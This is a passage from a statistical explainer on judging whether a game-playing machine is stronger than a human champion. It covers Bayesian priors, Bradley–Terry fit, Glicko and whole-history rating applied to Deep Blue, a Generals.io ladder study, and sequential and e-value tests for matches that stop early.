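*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains that the mean of such a prior has no effect if all players share it, because only differences in strength count, but its standard deviation determines how large those differences are likely to be before any games are observed. The table shows what a 5–0 win implies under a narrow and a wide normal prior on the difference between the players, and under two common priors on the winning probability, the uniform and the Jeffreys. The uniform prior is the one used for the earlier matches, and the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1.

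| Prior | Average estimated lead | 95% interval | Probability that the winner is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 100 points | 100 | −60 to 270 | 0.89 |
| Uniform winning probability | 400 | 30 to 950 | 0.98 |
| Normal, standard deviation 400 points | 480 | 70 to 1,020 | 0.99 |
| Jeffreys | 620 | 90 to 1,610 | 0.99 |

The estimated lead varies by a factor of six across the four priors, so five games give very little information about its size. Under all four, the winner is probably stronger, but this is partly because all four are centred on equality. Someone who expected the machine to be 200 points weaker, with a standard deviation of 100, would have given it a 2% chance of being stronger. After the 5–0 result, that person should raise the chance to 32%, and so still think the human is probably stronger.

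The tight prior suits two elite players whose ratings are known to be close. A new machine's strength could be almost anywhere, so the tight prior makes little sense for it, and a standard deviation of several hundred points is easier to defend. An evaluator who reports a rating lead after a clean sweep should also publish the prior behind it.

The prior's effect also depends on how many games are drawn. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues, 2026) compares three priors on a record of one win and seven draws. A uniform prior that counts draws as half-wins gives a probability of 0.63 that the winner is better. A prior that starts from an imaginary tie and ignores draws gives 1, which is absurd, and one that starts from an imaginary loss and ignores draws gives 0.50. After eight straight wins, the three give 0.998, 1 and 0.996. The choice of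 prior therefore matters a great deal for the drawish records typical of top-level chess, though hardly at all for one-sided ones.

### Do real games fit the model?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each player has one fixed strength, that games are independent, and that no player does better against a particular opponent than their two strengths imply.

Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, StarCraft, Scrabble, tennis and votes comparing chatbots. They split each dataset at random, estimated ratings from one part, and checked whether adding these ratings improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other part. If the model were true, the ratings would have improved the fit only by chance, but they improved it in all eight datasets, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for chess and Go and at most 0.001 for the rest. The team also found that players' skills changed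 over time.

With 185,000 chess players and 426,000 Go players, a test can detect very small departures from the Bradley–Terry model, and a wrong model may still predict well. Tang and colleagues compared Elo-type ratings with more flexible systems, including one that estimates a separate win rate for each pair. They measured log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. In StarCraft, where players averaged 39 games, Elo scored 0.571 and separate pair estimates scored 0.675. In Hearthstone, where each of the 27 contestants had more than 4,600 games, the more flexible systems did slightly better than Elo.

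When each player has few games, a simple model with some error is better than a flexible one that needs more data than is available. Matches against champions include very few games, so an evaluator who rejected the Bradley–Terry model outright would be left with a worse one.

Human–machine matches fit all three assumptions poorly. IBM's engineers changed Deep Blue between games of the 1997 match, as the rules allowed, and players also learn. The Glicko system, covered in the next section, lets strength change. Independence fails when one result affects the next, and Kasparov later said that the second game cost him the match because he could not recover from it.

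An advantage over one particular opponent distorts indirect comparisons most, because they assume that beating the opponents a player has beaten is evidence of being able to beat that player. The Dota 2 team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row had such an advantage, and no single strength for the program fits both those games and the rest of its record. Grandmasters who do especially well against computers may have a milder one. Piket, the second-lowest rated of Deep Junior's opponents at Dortmund, beat it, but they met once, and one game cannot distinguish such an advantage from an ordinary upset.

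A short direct match may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the chain of common opponents gives a program a 78% chance of beating the champion in each game, but the true chance is 50% because the champion handles programs well. If they play six decisive games, the most likely score is 3–3. A program with a real 78% chance would win three or fewer of the six about one time in eight, so a 3–3 score would not be strong enough evidence to reject the wrong prediction.

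In the extreme case, no consistent ranking exists. Wurth and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ⅔. The best Bradley–Terry fit rates all three equally and so predicts even odds in every pairing.

### When the shared scale speeds a decision and when it misleads

Wurth and colleagues also measured the benefits and drawbacks of the shared scale. They compared algorithms that search for good solutions to a problem, counting the one that found the better solution as the winner. They kept running contests until there was a 99% probability that one algorithm was ahead of another, or that the two were practically equal. One version of the procedure used Bradley–Terry, and another estimated each pair separately.

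The shared scale saved few contests in simulations designed so that it held. With four algorithms, separate estimates needed only 4% more contests than Bradley–Terry. Wurth and colleagues also tried the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several contestants at once. Separate estimates needed 2% more contests than this model with four algorithms and 15% more with eight. Evidence about one pair helps with another only through the contestants they share, so the scale should be most useful in a large pool.

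On recorded runs of real algorithms, however, where no shared scale holds exactly, Bradley–Terry made more errors than the probabilities attached to its verdicts implied. When declaring one algorithm ahead of another, it made 1.36 times the expected number of errors, while separate estimates made 0.70 times the expected number. When declaring two algorithms practically equal, Bradley–Terry made 4.6 times the expected number.

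Most of the excess came from representing 66 win probabilities, one for each pair of twelve algorithms, with only eleven free ratings. When Wurth and colleagues scored the verdicts against the best possible Bradley–Terry fit to all the data instead of against the truth, the figure fell from 1.36 to 1.09. More data would not remove this error, because it comes from the model's structure.

The mistakes that mattered most were in close contests. In one set of runs, the stronger of two algorithms was ahead at every time limit except the shortest, where its true win probability was 0.491. The Plackett–Luce fit put that probability between 0.52 and 0.55, and so wrongly eliminated the other algorithm in ten races out of twenty. The contest is similarly close when a machine is just drawing level with the champion. An error of a few percentage points, introduced by games involving other players, can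 then reverse which one appears stronger, and only games between the two can correct it.

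## How does Glicko handle a player whose strength changes?

Rating systems relax the Bradley–Terry assumption of fixed strength by updating each player's strength as results arrive. Elo's own system does so with a single rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (points scored − points expected).

In Elo, the update factor K sets how far a result moves a rating. If everyone has the same K, a newcomer's rating adjusts no faster than a veteran's. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, also objects that Elo does not distinguish a rating based on three games from one based on three thousand. Glickman, a statistician, designed the Glicko system in the mid-1990s to fix this weakness.

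### The update, step by step

Glicko keeps two numbers for each player. The rating r is the best estimate of the player's strength on the Elo scale. The rating deviation, RD, is the standard deviation of that estimate, so a player with a rating of 2700 and a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between 2600 and 2800. Organizers group games into rating periods, such as a month, and update everyone at the end of each period. Glickman, in *GLICKO-BOOST*, sets out the formulas for a later variant. Without that variant's extra terms, the update has five steps:

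1. Let the uncertainty grow with time. The deviation becomes √(RD_old² + c²), up to a ceiling of 350, where c is a constant that the organizers choose.
2. Discount uncertain opponents. Each opponent gets a weight g = 1/√(1 + 3q²RD_opp²/π²), where RD_opp is the opponent's deviation and q = ln(10)/400 = 0.00576. The weight is 0.995 for an opponent with a deviation of 30 and 0.67 for one with a deviation of 350.
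3. Work out the expected score in each game, E = 1/(1 + 10^(−g(r − r_opp)/400)). This is the Elo formula with the rating gap shrunk by g.
4. Reduce the deviation to account for the new games: 1/RD_new² = 1/RD² + q² × (the sum of g²E(1 − E) over the games).
5. Move the rating: r_new = r + q × RD_new² × (the sum of g(s − E) over the games), where s is the result of each game.

Step 5 is Elo's rule with q × RD_new² in place of K. In effect, each Glicko player has their own K, which is large while their rating is uncertain and shrinks as they play more games.

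Under Step 4, the deviation falls slowly. A new player with a deviation of 350 who faces evenly matched, well-established opponents has a deviation of about 175 after three games, 132 after six, 97 after twelve and 76 after twenty. The deviation falls more slowly when the opponents' ratings are also uncertain. *ChessArena* (2025), which uses Glicko to rate language models that play chess against each other, needs about 30 games to bring a newcomer's deviation below 100.

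The constant c reflects a judgement about how fast players' strength changes, and organizers choose different values. RSTT, a Python ranking library, defaults to 63.2 points per period, which raises an idle player's deviation from 50 to 350 in 30 periods. The International Correspondence Chess Federation uses 25 points, and under its rules (ICCF, 2025) the passage of time alone never raises a deviation above 120.

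### Deep Blue's two matches

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996, with one win, two draws and three losses, and won the second 3½–2½ in May 1997. To run Glicko on these results, we assume that Deep Blue starts with the same rating as Kasparov and the 350-point deviation of an unknown player. We give Kasparov a deviation of 30 because he had a long tournament record.

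In 1996 Deep Blue was therefore expected to score 3 points, and it scored 2. Its deviation falls from 350 to 132, and its rating changes by 0.00576 × 132² × 0.995 × (2 − 3), or about −100 points. Kasparov gains only 3 points, because his deviation is small and Deep Blue's is large. An Elo system with K = 10 would have moved each of them by 10 points, leaving Deep Blue only 20 points behind the world champion after a 4–2 loss.

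We get the probability that one player is stronger than another by dividing the rating gap by √(RD₁² + RD₂²) and looking up the result in the cumulative normal distribution. After the 1996 match, this gives a 23% probability that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

The 1997 result depends on what the rating system assumes about the 15 months between the matches. The table compares four assumptions, holding Kasparov's rating and deviation fixed. Ratings are relative to his, with deviations in brackets.

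| Treatment of the 1997 machine | Deep Blue before the match | Deep Blue after the match | Probability that it was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same player, no change in strength | −100 (132) | −25 (99) | 40% |
| Same player, slow drift | −100 (154) | −13 (107) | 45% |
| Same player, c = 63.2 each month | −100 (278) | +31 (131) | 59% |
| New player | 0 (350) | +50 (132) | 64% |

The slow drift in the second row is the rate the computer scientist Rémi Coulom fitted to players on a Go server. It amounts to a standard deviation of 79 points over the gap between the matches.

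The match score is the same in every row, but the favourite switches from Kasparov to Deep Blue when the assumed standard deviation of the change in strength between the matches passes about 120 points. An evaluator who treats the rebuilt machine as the player who lost in 1996 concludes that Kasparov was probably still ahead, while one who treats it as a newcomer concludes that Deep Blue probably was. Twelve games are too few to determine how large the change was, so the evaluator has to use outside knowledge.

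Neither extreme describes an upgrade well. Discarding the 1996 games wastes information, because the 1997 machine had the same basic design. But Glicko's drift is a random walk, equally likely to go up or down, whereas doubling a program's search speed is more likely to make it stronger than weaker. It would be better to start the new version's rating above the old one's, by an amount estimated from games between the two. If such games had shown that the upgrade was worth 50 points, and nothing else in the calculation had changed, the first row of the table would have ended at even odds. A program can easily play its predecessor hundreds of times, although a gain measured that way may not carry over fully to games against humans.

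### What volatility adds

Glicko applies the same c to everyone. Glicko-2, which Glickman published in 2000, adds a third number for each player, the volatility, which measures how erratic the player's results have been. When results repeatedly differ from what the rating predicts, the player's skill may have jumped, so the system increases the deviation and the rating then moves further than usual. When the results become consistent again, the deviation shrinks.

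A short match rarely produces a result surprising enough to trigger this mechanism, though it seems well suited to detecting an upgraded machine. Glicko-boost, the variant that Glickman entered in a chess forecasting contest, uses a simpler form of the same idea and is easy to check by hand. It increases a player's rating deviation only if the player scored more than 1.96 standard deviations above the expected score. A player whose strength hasn't changed does that by chance about 2.5% of the time.

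If Deep Blue had been rated 100 points below Kasparov in 1997, its expected score would have been 2.2 points out of six. It scored 3.5, 1.1 standard deviations above expectation, so the rule would not have raised its rating deviation. Deep Blue would have needed 4½ points to trigger the rule, and even then the increase would have been small. With Glickman's fitted constants, a result 3 standard deviations better than expected raises a player's rating deviation by 21% plus 17.5 points, which would take Deep Blue's from 132 to about 177, half that of a new player.

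Glicko-2 also needs more games than a match provides. The documentation of glicko2.js, a JavaScript implementation, repeats Glickman's advice that the system works best with an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player in each rating period. *Mixture of Masters* argues that Glicko-2 is preferable to Elo when games are few. This is right in the sense that Glicko-2 reports its uncertainty, but that does not mean six games are enough to detect whether a program has changed.

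### Re-estimating the whole past

Glicko only works forwards in time: after each period it stores every player's rating and deviation, and it never revisits the games. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives an example of the information this loses. Suppose players A and B join at the same time and play many games against each other but none against anyone else. If A then plays established opponents and turns out to be much stronger than expected, B must be stronger too, but Glicko leaves B's rating unchanged.

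Whole-history rating keeps every game and estimates a separate strength for each player on each day they competed. It assumes that a player's strength follows a random walk between those days, and finds the most probable set of strengths for all players and dates at once, given all the results. A new game can therefore change the estimate of how strong someone was a year earlier.

The Deep Blue matches show how Glicko and whole-history rating differ. With the same starting values and the slow drift from the table, Glicko puts the 1996 machine 100 points behind Kasparov and never revises that figure. Whole-history rating uses the 1997 result to revise it to 37 points, and puts the 1997 machine 15 points behind. Both methods give a 45% probability that the 1997 machine was stronger than Kasparov, because they use the same twelve games and the same drift. If the machine improved because of an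 upgrade between the matches, whole-history rating is wrong to raise its estimate of the 1996 machine, which did not have that upgrade.

Coulom tested the methods on games from the KGS Go server, tuning each on about 727,000 games and measuring how often it picked the winner in 2.3 million later ones. Whole-history rating was right 55.79% of the time, Glicko 55.52% and Elo 55.12%. These differences are small but larger than chance would explain, and all the figures are close to 50% because the server pairs players of similar strength. A Bradley–Terry fit that gave each player one fixed strength was right 55.67% of the time, more often than Glicko. On that server, using all the old games mattered more than allowing for change, probably because experienced players, whose strength is stable, outnumbered beginners.

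Whole-history rating predicted best with a similarly slow drift, one with a standard deviation of 71 points over a year. That rate mostly describes settled human players, so the 45% in the table probably understates how much Deep Blue could have changed.

### Jumps, draws and small pools

Glicko's random walk reasonably describes a person who trains, ages or loses form. A program's strength stays constant until somebody installs a new version, then changes all at once. Increasing the deviation a little every month therefore adds unnecessary uncertainty about an unchanged program and too little about one that has just been updated. An evaluator who knows the release dates can do better by giving each version its own rating, holding the deviation constant between releases, and linking successive versions through a prior on the size of the improvement.

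Glicko also counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, so it treats each of the five draws in the two sides' twelve games as evidence that they were close in strength. But strong players often draw even when one is better. In correspondence chess, the best players draw nearly all their games, and according to Glickman, this left the top ratings almost stationary under the federation's old Elo-based system.

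The federation replaced that system in 2023 with an extension of Glicko that Glickman designed. It assigns separate probabilities to a win, a draw and a loss, and assumes that two players rated 1500 draw 60% of their games and two rated 2500 draw 80%. When draws are this common, decisive games provide most of the evidence about a player's strength. In ICCF's official worked example, a player rated 1900, with a deviation of 80, beats a 1750, draws with a 2000 and loses to a 2300. The new system raises the player's rating by 4 points, while plain Glicko raises it by 11. The draw with the stronger opponent adds 4.5 points under plain Glicko and 1.5 under the new system, and the loss subtracts 3 points under plain Glicko and 12 under the new system.

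Another problem is that Glicko only approximates the posterior. It takes one correcting step from the starting rating, and that step can go too far if the deviation is large and the starting rating is far off. If the new-player calculation for 1997 had started Deep Blue 200 points below Kasparov instead of level with him, Glicko would have moved it up by 266 points, to 66 above him. That lead is larger than the one it gets after starting level, and larger than the 58 points that the match score implies by itself. Lowering the starting rating should not raise the final one. In a large pool, later games correct such errors, but after a single match there are no later games. For six games, an evaluator should compute the posterior exactly, which takes a few lines of code.

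### A machine on a public ladder

Rating systems work best where many people play often. In 2026, Straka and colleagues tested a program in such a setting, the online game Generals.io, in which two players expand across a grid that they can only partly see and try to capture each other's base. The site has a public ladder that rates players and pairs them automatically. The researchers trained their program entirely through self-play, for seven days on four graphics processors. They then entered it on the ladder from 8 April to 8 June, using two accounts to collect games faster. The program did not change during that time, so its results avoid the usual problem of mixing different versions.

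The program played 1,147 rated games and won 946 (82.5%). The site measures strength in stars, and the highest-rated humans the program met had peaked at about 109. The program won 88% of its games against humans below 80 stars and 70% against those with 100 or more. From this trend, the researchers estimated that an opponent would need 132 stars to win half the games (interval 120 to 151). This estimate extrapolates beyond any human on the ladder. When the researchers used only opponents with at least 90 stars, the interval widened to between 108 and 217.

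The program's records of 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest humans include games played up to 20 September, after the two-month window had closed. Inside the window, the records were 184–65 and 25–17. The first record is overwhelming with or without the later games. The second passes the 5% test only if the eight later games are included, of which the program won seven. A player of equal strength would do at least as well as 25–17 about 14% of the time, but at least as well as 32–18 only 3% of the time.

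The program also came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its time on the ladder. Straka and colleagues point out that these are not ten independent tests, since each week's ratings build on those of the week before.

To find out whether anyone else on the ladder might be as good, they took all 173,776 ranked games from the two months, played by 14,616 players, and recalculated everyone's Elo rating from a common start of 1500, using three values of K. To measure the role of luck, they created 20,000 alternative histories and recalculated all the ratings for each one. They built each history by drawing whole days of games at random, with repetition, to keep together games that may have influenced each other. The table gives the program's lead over the next player and the share of alternative histories in which another player's rating was at least as high.

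| Update factor K | Program's rating | Lead over the next player | Somebody else as high, all players | Somebody else as high, players with 100+ games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2002 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2128 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 2305 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

### Why the update factor matters so much

The program's lead hardly depends on K, but the doubt about it rises from 0.3% to 25% as K increases. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games, which is about 40 games when K is 10 and only about 10 when K is 40. With K at 40, the calculation effectively ignores all but the last 10 or so of the program's 1,147 games, and another player can overtake it after a lucky week.

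Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, finds that this noise gives each settled rating a variance of about 174K/2, because every game moves the rating up or down. The gap between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about √(174K), or 42 points for K = 10, 59 for K = 20 and 83 for K = 40. Szczecinski recommends calling one player better only when the lead is at least this large, which gives about 84% confidence. An Elo rating with a fixed K is therefore like a Glicko rating whose deviation never shrinks with more games.

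The program's lead easily passes that test at every K. Against one particular rival, the formula gives a chance of about 0.01%, 1% or 3%, depending on K, that the rival is actually stronger. The other figures are larger because the program has to stay ahead of thousands of players at once, and with a large K some of them will have high ratings after a run of good results. With K at 20 and the comparison limited to players with at least 50 games, the top rival in 43% of the alternative histories had played only 50 to 100 games.

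A small K, by contrast, moves ratings too slowly. Everyone starts at 1500, and by Szczecinski's formula a player's rating needs about 70 games to cover 63% of the distance to its proper level when K is 10, but only 17 when K is 40. Only 571 of the program's rivals played 100 games or more, so with K at 10 most ratings were still moving toward their proper levels when the two months ended. This compressed the scale, and the program's own rating was 300 points lower with K at 10 than with K at 40. With K at 10, a strong human who played 30 games would have covered only about a third of the distance and looked weaker than they were, so the 0.3% is probably too low.

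Straka and colleagues prefer K = 10 because FIDE uses it for established players rated 2400 or above. A better reason is that their program never changed, so its early games were as informative as its late ones. Its human rivals could improve or lose form, so their recent games should count more. No single K suits both the program and its rivals, and Glicko solves this problem by giving each player an individual deviation.

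The researchers also ran OpenSkill, a system similar to Glicko that keeps an average and an uncertainty for each player. Among players with at least 100 games, it gave a 0.7% to 2.3% probability that someone was stronger than the program, depending on how much drift they allowed. These are the most credible estimates for players active on the ladder, because they use the program's whole record without assuming that a newcomer's rating is as certain as the program's.

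But the OpenSkill estimates, like Deep Blue's, depend on how uncertainty grows with time. In a second run, the researchers increased a player's uncertainty by a third of a point for each idle day after the first two, a rule they inferred from the site's displayed ratings. The program still ranked first, but the probability that somebody else was stronger rose to between 28% and 35%. Under that rule, a month away adds more than 9 points of uncertainty, about as much as the program's lead of 9 to 13 OpenSkill points. So most of the extra doubt concerns people who had stopped playing. The ladder games cannot remove this doubt, because the program never met those players at their current strength.

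## When can evaluators stop playing?

The calculations so far assume that the organizers fixed the number of games in advance. In practice, people watch the score and decide whether to play another game or match. A p-value calculated without accounting for this understates how often luck produces an impressive record.

### Stopping on a good result

Suppose a machine is exactly as strong as the champion and no game ends in a draw. An evaluator plays up to twenty games, runs a one-sided test after each, and announces that the machine is stronger as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. This can first happen at 5–0, a score that occurs by chance in 3.1% of matches. The later scores that can trigger an announcement are 7–1, 9–2, 10–3, 12–4 and 13–5. In total, the evaluator makes a false announcement in 9.9% of matches. An evaluator who tested only once, after the twentieth game, would require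 at least 15 wins and would be wrong in 2.1% of matches. With no limit on the number of games, an evaluator who tested after every game would be certain to make a false announcement eventually.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of a treatment with no effect. Checking the data twenty times raised the false alarm rate from the intended 2.5% to 13–15%.

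Match organizers can stop after a favorable result without calculating anything. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 but won a second match, after which IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine. A company could keep asking for matches until its machine won, then stop. If the machine were only as strong as the champion and half of all games were drawn, it would win a six-game match 39% of the time, at least one of two matches 62% of the time, and at least one of three 77% of the time.

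Ending a match once one side has clinched it does less harm. The unplayed games could not have changed the winner, and the one-sided p-value is the same. But stopping early exaggerates the winning margin on average. Between equal players in a best-of-five match without draws, the winner takes an average of 69% of the points if they play all five games, and 76% if they stop at the third win. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played on after AlphaGo had won the first three games, and Lee won the fourth. Had they stopped, the record would have been 3–0, which gives no finite estimate of AlphaGo's lead.

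A p-value also depends on what the organizers would have done if the games had gone differently. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the example of a 50-patient trial whose sponsor will pay for 30 more patients if the result looks promising enough. He learns that the p-value is 0.1 and cancels the extension. The p-value is invalid even though nobody added a patient, because other results would have led to a larger trial. Similarly, the p-value of the 1997 match depends on whether IBM would have asked for a third match after a second defeat, which nobody can now be sure of.

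### Wald's test

If evaluators fix the stopping limits beforehand and set them high enough, they can check the results after every game. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to do this for wartime quality control, which he named the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The evaluator first chooses two hypotheses. Here, let them be that the machine wins 50% of decisive games, or that it wins 75%, a lead of 191 Elo points. A win is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 times as probable. After w wins and l losses, the evidence for the stronger machine is the likelihood ratio

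Λ = 1.5^w × 0.5^l.

Play continues until Λ reaches an upper limit A, which favours the stronger machine, or a lower limit B, which favours equality. Let α be the probability of stopping at A when the sides are equal, and β the probability of stopping at B when the machine wins 75% of games. Any sequence of results that ends at A is at least A times as probable if the machine is stronger as if the sides are equal. These sequences have a total probability of 1 − β if the machine is stronger and α if the sides are equal, so 1 − β must be at least A × α. Wald ignored the small amount by which Λ usually overshoots a limit and set A = (1 − β)/α. The same argument for the lower limit gives B = β/(1 − α).

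For error rates of 5% and 20%, the upper stopping threshold A is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and the lower threshold B is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Seven straight wins by the machine give a likelihood ratio Λ of 17.1, which exceeds A and ends the match in the machine's favour. Scores of 9–1, 11–2, 12–3 and 14–4, with the machine's wins listed first, do the same. The match ends in favour of equality at 0–3, 1–3, 2–4, 4–5 or 6–6.

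Wald's approximation for the average length divides the average logarithm of the final evidence by the average gain per game. For a machine that wins 75% of decisive games, this is 1.91/0.131, or about 15 games. Adding up the possible sequences gives 17, since the approximation ignores how far Λ overshoots the limits. The overshoot also makes the test more accurate than planned, with error rates of about 4.6% and 15%. A test with a fixed number of games needs 28 to be as accurate, or 23 to reach the planned 80% power. When the sides are equal, the sequential test stops after 12 games on average.

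Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, under either hypothesis, no test with the same error rates needs fewer games on average than the sequential probability ratio test. But the organizers can't know in advance how long a match will last. If the machine won 75% of its games, about a quarter of matches would still be undecided after 23 games, which makes it hard to schedule a venue and a human champion.

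The result also applies only to the two chosen hypotheses. A machine that wins 63% of decisive games is 93 points ahead, about halfway between them. The test would take about 20 games on average and end in favour of equality about 60% of the time. Stopping at the lower limit is therefore evidence against a lead of 191 points, but the machine may still be ahead.

Choosing a closer alternative makes matches longer. If the second hypothesis is a 65% share, each win multiplies the evidence by only 1.3, so the match lasts 11 games even if the machine wins them all. For a machine that strong, Wald's approximation gives an average of 42 games, compared with 70 for a fixed-length test. That is still far more games than any champion has agreed to play.

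In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, with the 50% and 75% hypotheses, the evidence after each game would have been 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 1.7 and 2.5. It never came near the 16 needed to end Wald's test, and AlphaGo would have needed five more straight wins to reach it. The 5–0 win over Fan Hui gives 7.6 and the 3–0 win over Ke Jie gives 3.4, so none of the three matches would have ended the test by itself.

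### What thousands of engine games make possible

Chess programmers use sequential tests every day. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a system called Fishtest, which plays the new version against the old one on volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the system uses a generalised form of Wald's test. The ordinary form requires the exact probability of every result under each hypothesis, but nobody knows beforehand how often two versions will draw. The generalised form estimates these unknown probabilities by maximum likelihood from the games already played.

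The two versions play pairs of games from the same opening, with each taking White once. Each version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a pair. If the opening strongly favours White, each version tends to win one game, so the pair ends 1–1 and the opening's effect cancels out. Pair scores therefore vary less than the combined scores of two unrelated games, so the test needs fewer games. Two testers in the forum thread *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* measured variance reductions of 15% and 17%.

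Fishtest also sets its limits in "normalised Elo". On this scale, the expected length of a test depends only on the limits chosen, not on the draw rate or the set of openings.

*Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, gives a typical result. The test compared a gain of 0 Elo points with a gain of 5, with error rates of 5% and 10%. After 4,186 games, the new version had won 1,197, lost 1,030 and drawn 1,959. The log-likelihood ratio had reached 2.90, just past the limit of 2.89, so the test ended in the new version's favour. The estimated gain was 13.9 ± 7.6 points. From the guide's counts, pairing reduced the variance by only about 3%.

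Each version had eight seconds per game plus a small increment per move. The 1997 match's prize fund came to about $183,000 per game, and at the same rate a match of that length would need a fund of about $770 million.

The same limits would be useless for a match against a champion. With hypotheses of 0 and 5 points and no draws, each win multiplies the evidence by only 1.014, so the machine would have to win 203 games in a row. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, writes in the thread *sprt and margin of error* that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones.

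Choosing hypotheses further apart solves only that problem. The generalised test's error rates are guaranteed only in the limit, as the chosen error rates shrink and tests grow long. A dozen games give only six pairs, from which the evaluator would have to estimate the frequencies of five possible outcomes. Fishtest's approximation also estimates the variance from the results so far. After a few straight wins that estimate is zero, and the evidence would seem infinitely strong.

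When the opponent is human, the first game of a pair also affects the second. An engine plays the second game as if the first had never happened, but a champion who has just lost from an opening will have thought about it before playing it from the other side. Champions also tire and learn during a match, so their chances of winning change from game to game, and a dozen games are too few to estimate those changes.

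### Betting against equality

An e-value measures evidence without requiring the players' chances to stay the same. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bettor's money. The bettor starts with one dollar and, before each game, bets some of the money on the machine at odds that would be fair if the players were equal. Whatever the bettor has after the game carries over to the next one.

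If the machine is never better than its opponent, the bettor can't expect a profit, whatever rule they use for quitting. Suppose they plan to quit when they reach $20. If the probability of reaching it were greater than 5%, they would end with more on average than the $1 they started with, which is impossible at fair odds. The probability of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, no matter how many games they play or how often they check. Jean Ville proved this in 1939.

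For games with draws, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a suitable bet. After each game, the bettor's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − ½),

where x is the machine's score in the game (1, ½ or 0) and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 2. The bettor can change λ between games but must choose it before each one starts. With λ = 1, a win multiplies the money by 1.5, a draw leaves it unchanged and a loss halves it.

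These are the same factors as in Wald's test of 50% against 75%. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that Wald's test without its lower limit is an e-value test. The upper limit is then 1/0.05 = 20 instead of 16, so reaching it takes eight straight wins instead of seven.

If the machine's expected score in the next game, given everything that has happened so far, is E, the money is multiplied on average by 1 + λ(E − ½). This is at most 1 whenever E is at most ½, and the guarantee needs no other assumption. The games do not have to be independent, the draw rate can vary, the champion can get tired or find a weakness, and the engineers can change the program overnight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that their method works even if an adversary sees each bet and then chooses the probabilities for the next game, as long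 as the expected score stays at the value under test.

A bettor can also carry money from one match to the next, even if the first result decides whether there is a second match. Someone who bet on AlphaGo with λ = 1 throughout its three matches would have had $7.59 after Fan Hui's five losses and $25.63, which is past $20, after the third game against Lee Sedol. They would have had $65 after the games with Ke Jie. Nobody is known to have fixed such a bet in advance, so the figures are only an illustration.

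*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses e-values for a similar conflict of interest. A drug company pays for a series of trials and decides after each one whether to run another. The regulator multiplies the e-values from all the trials and approves the drug once the product passes a limit fixed in advance. The company can quit at any time without raising the probability that the regulator approves a drug that falls short of the standard. With a baseline success rate of ½, the paper's formula multiplies the product by 1.46 for each success and 0.54 for each failure, almost the same as the bet on AlphaGo.

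A regulator could apply the same protocol to a company that owns a game-playing program, but would have to see every trial. The guarantee holds no matter when the company stops, but not if it leaves out private games that its program lost.

### The price of stopping at any time

Freedom to stop at any time weakens the evidence. The table compares the one-sided p-value of each match, which assumes the organizers fixed its length in advance, with the bettor's final money for λ = 1. One divided by that amount is a p-value that is valid whatever rule ended the match.

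| Match | Wins–losses (draws) | p-value for a fixed length | Final money | p-value for any stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo–Fan Hui | 5–0 | 0.031 | $7.59 | 0.13 |
| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 0.19 | $2.53 | 0.40 |
| AlphaGo–Ke Jie | 3–0 | 0.125 | $3.38 | 0.30 |
| Obscuro–top-ranked human | 16–4 | 0.006 | $41 | 0.024 |
| Ataraxos–Niemeijer | 15–1 (4) | 0.0003 | $219 | 0.005 |

The two twenty-game matches still pass the 5% test, but the 5–0 win no longer does. A bettor who stakes almost nothing ends up with about a dollar however strong the machine is, so a small final amount is not evidence that the players were equal.

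The same method gives a lower limit for the machine's expected score. The bettor plays a separate betting game against each possible value and discards the value if the money reaches $20. With bets designed for a 75% share, Obscuro's 16–4 record gives a lower limit of about 20 Elo points on its lead. A one-sided 95% limit that assumes the match was planned at twenty games is 70 points.

In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated clinical trials, an e-value test with twenty checks at fixed times detected a real effect in 72% of trials, compared with 86% for a standard sequential design with limits calibrated for those checks. When the researchers checked continuously, the e-value test detected the effect more often than the standard design. An evaluator who is sure to keep to a known schedule should therefore use a test built for it.

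Brannath and Fischer explain why the loss is unavoidable. A test that uses its full 5% allowance for false alarms must leave the bettor with either exactly $20 or nothing. An e-value test can also end with $8, which the bettor can stake on the next match. Evaluators who want the option to continue therefore can't use the full allowance.

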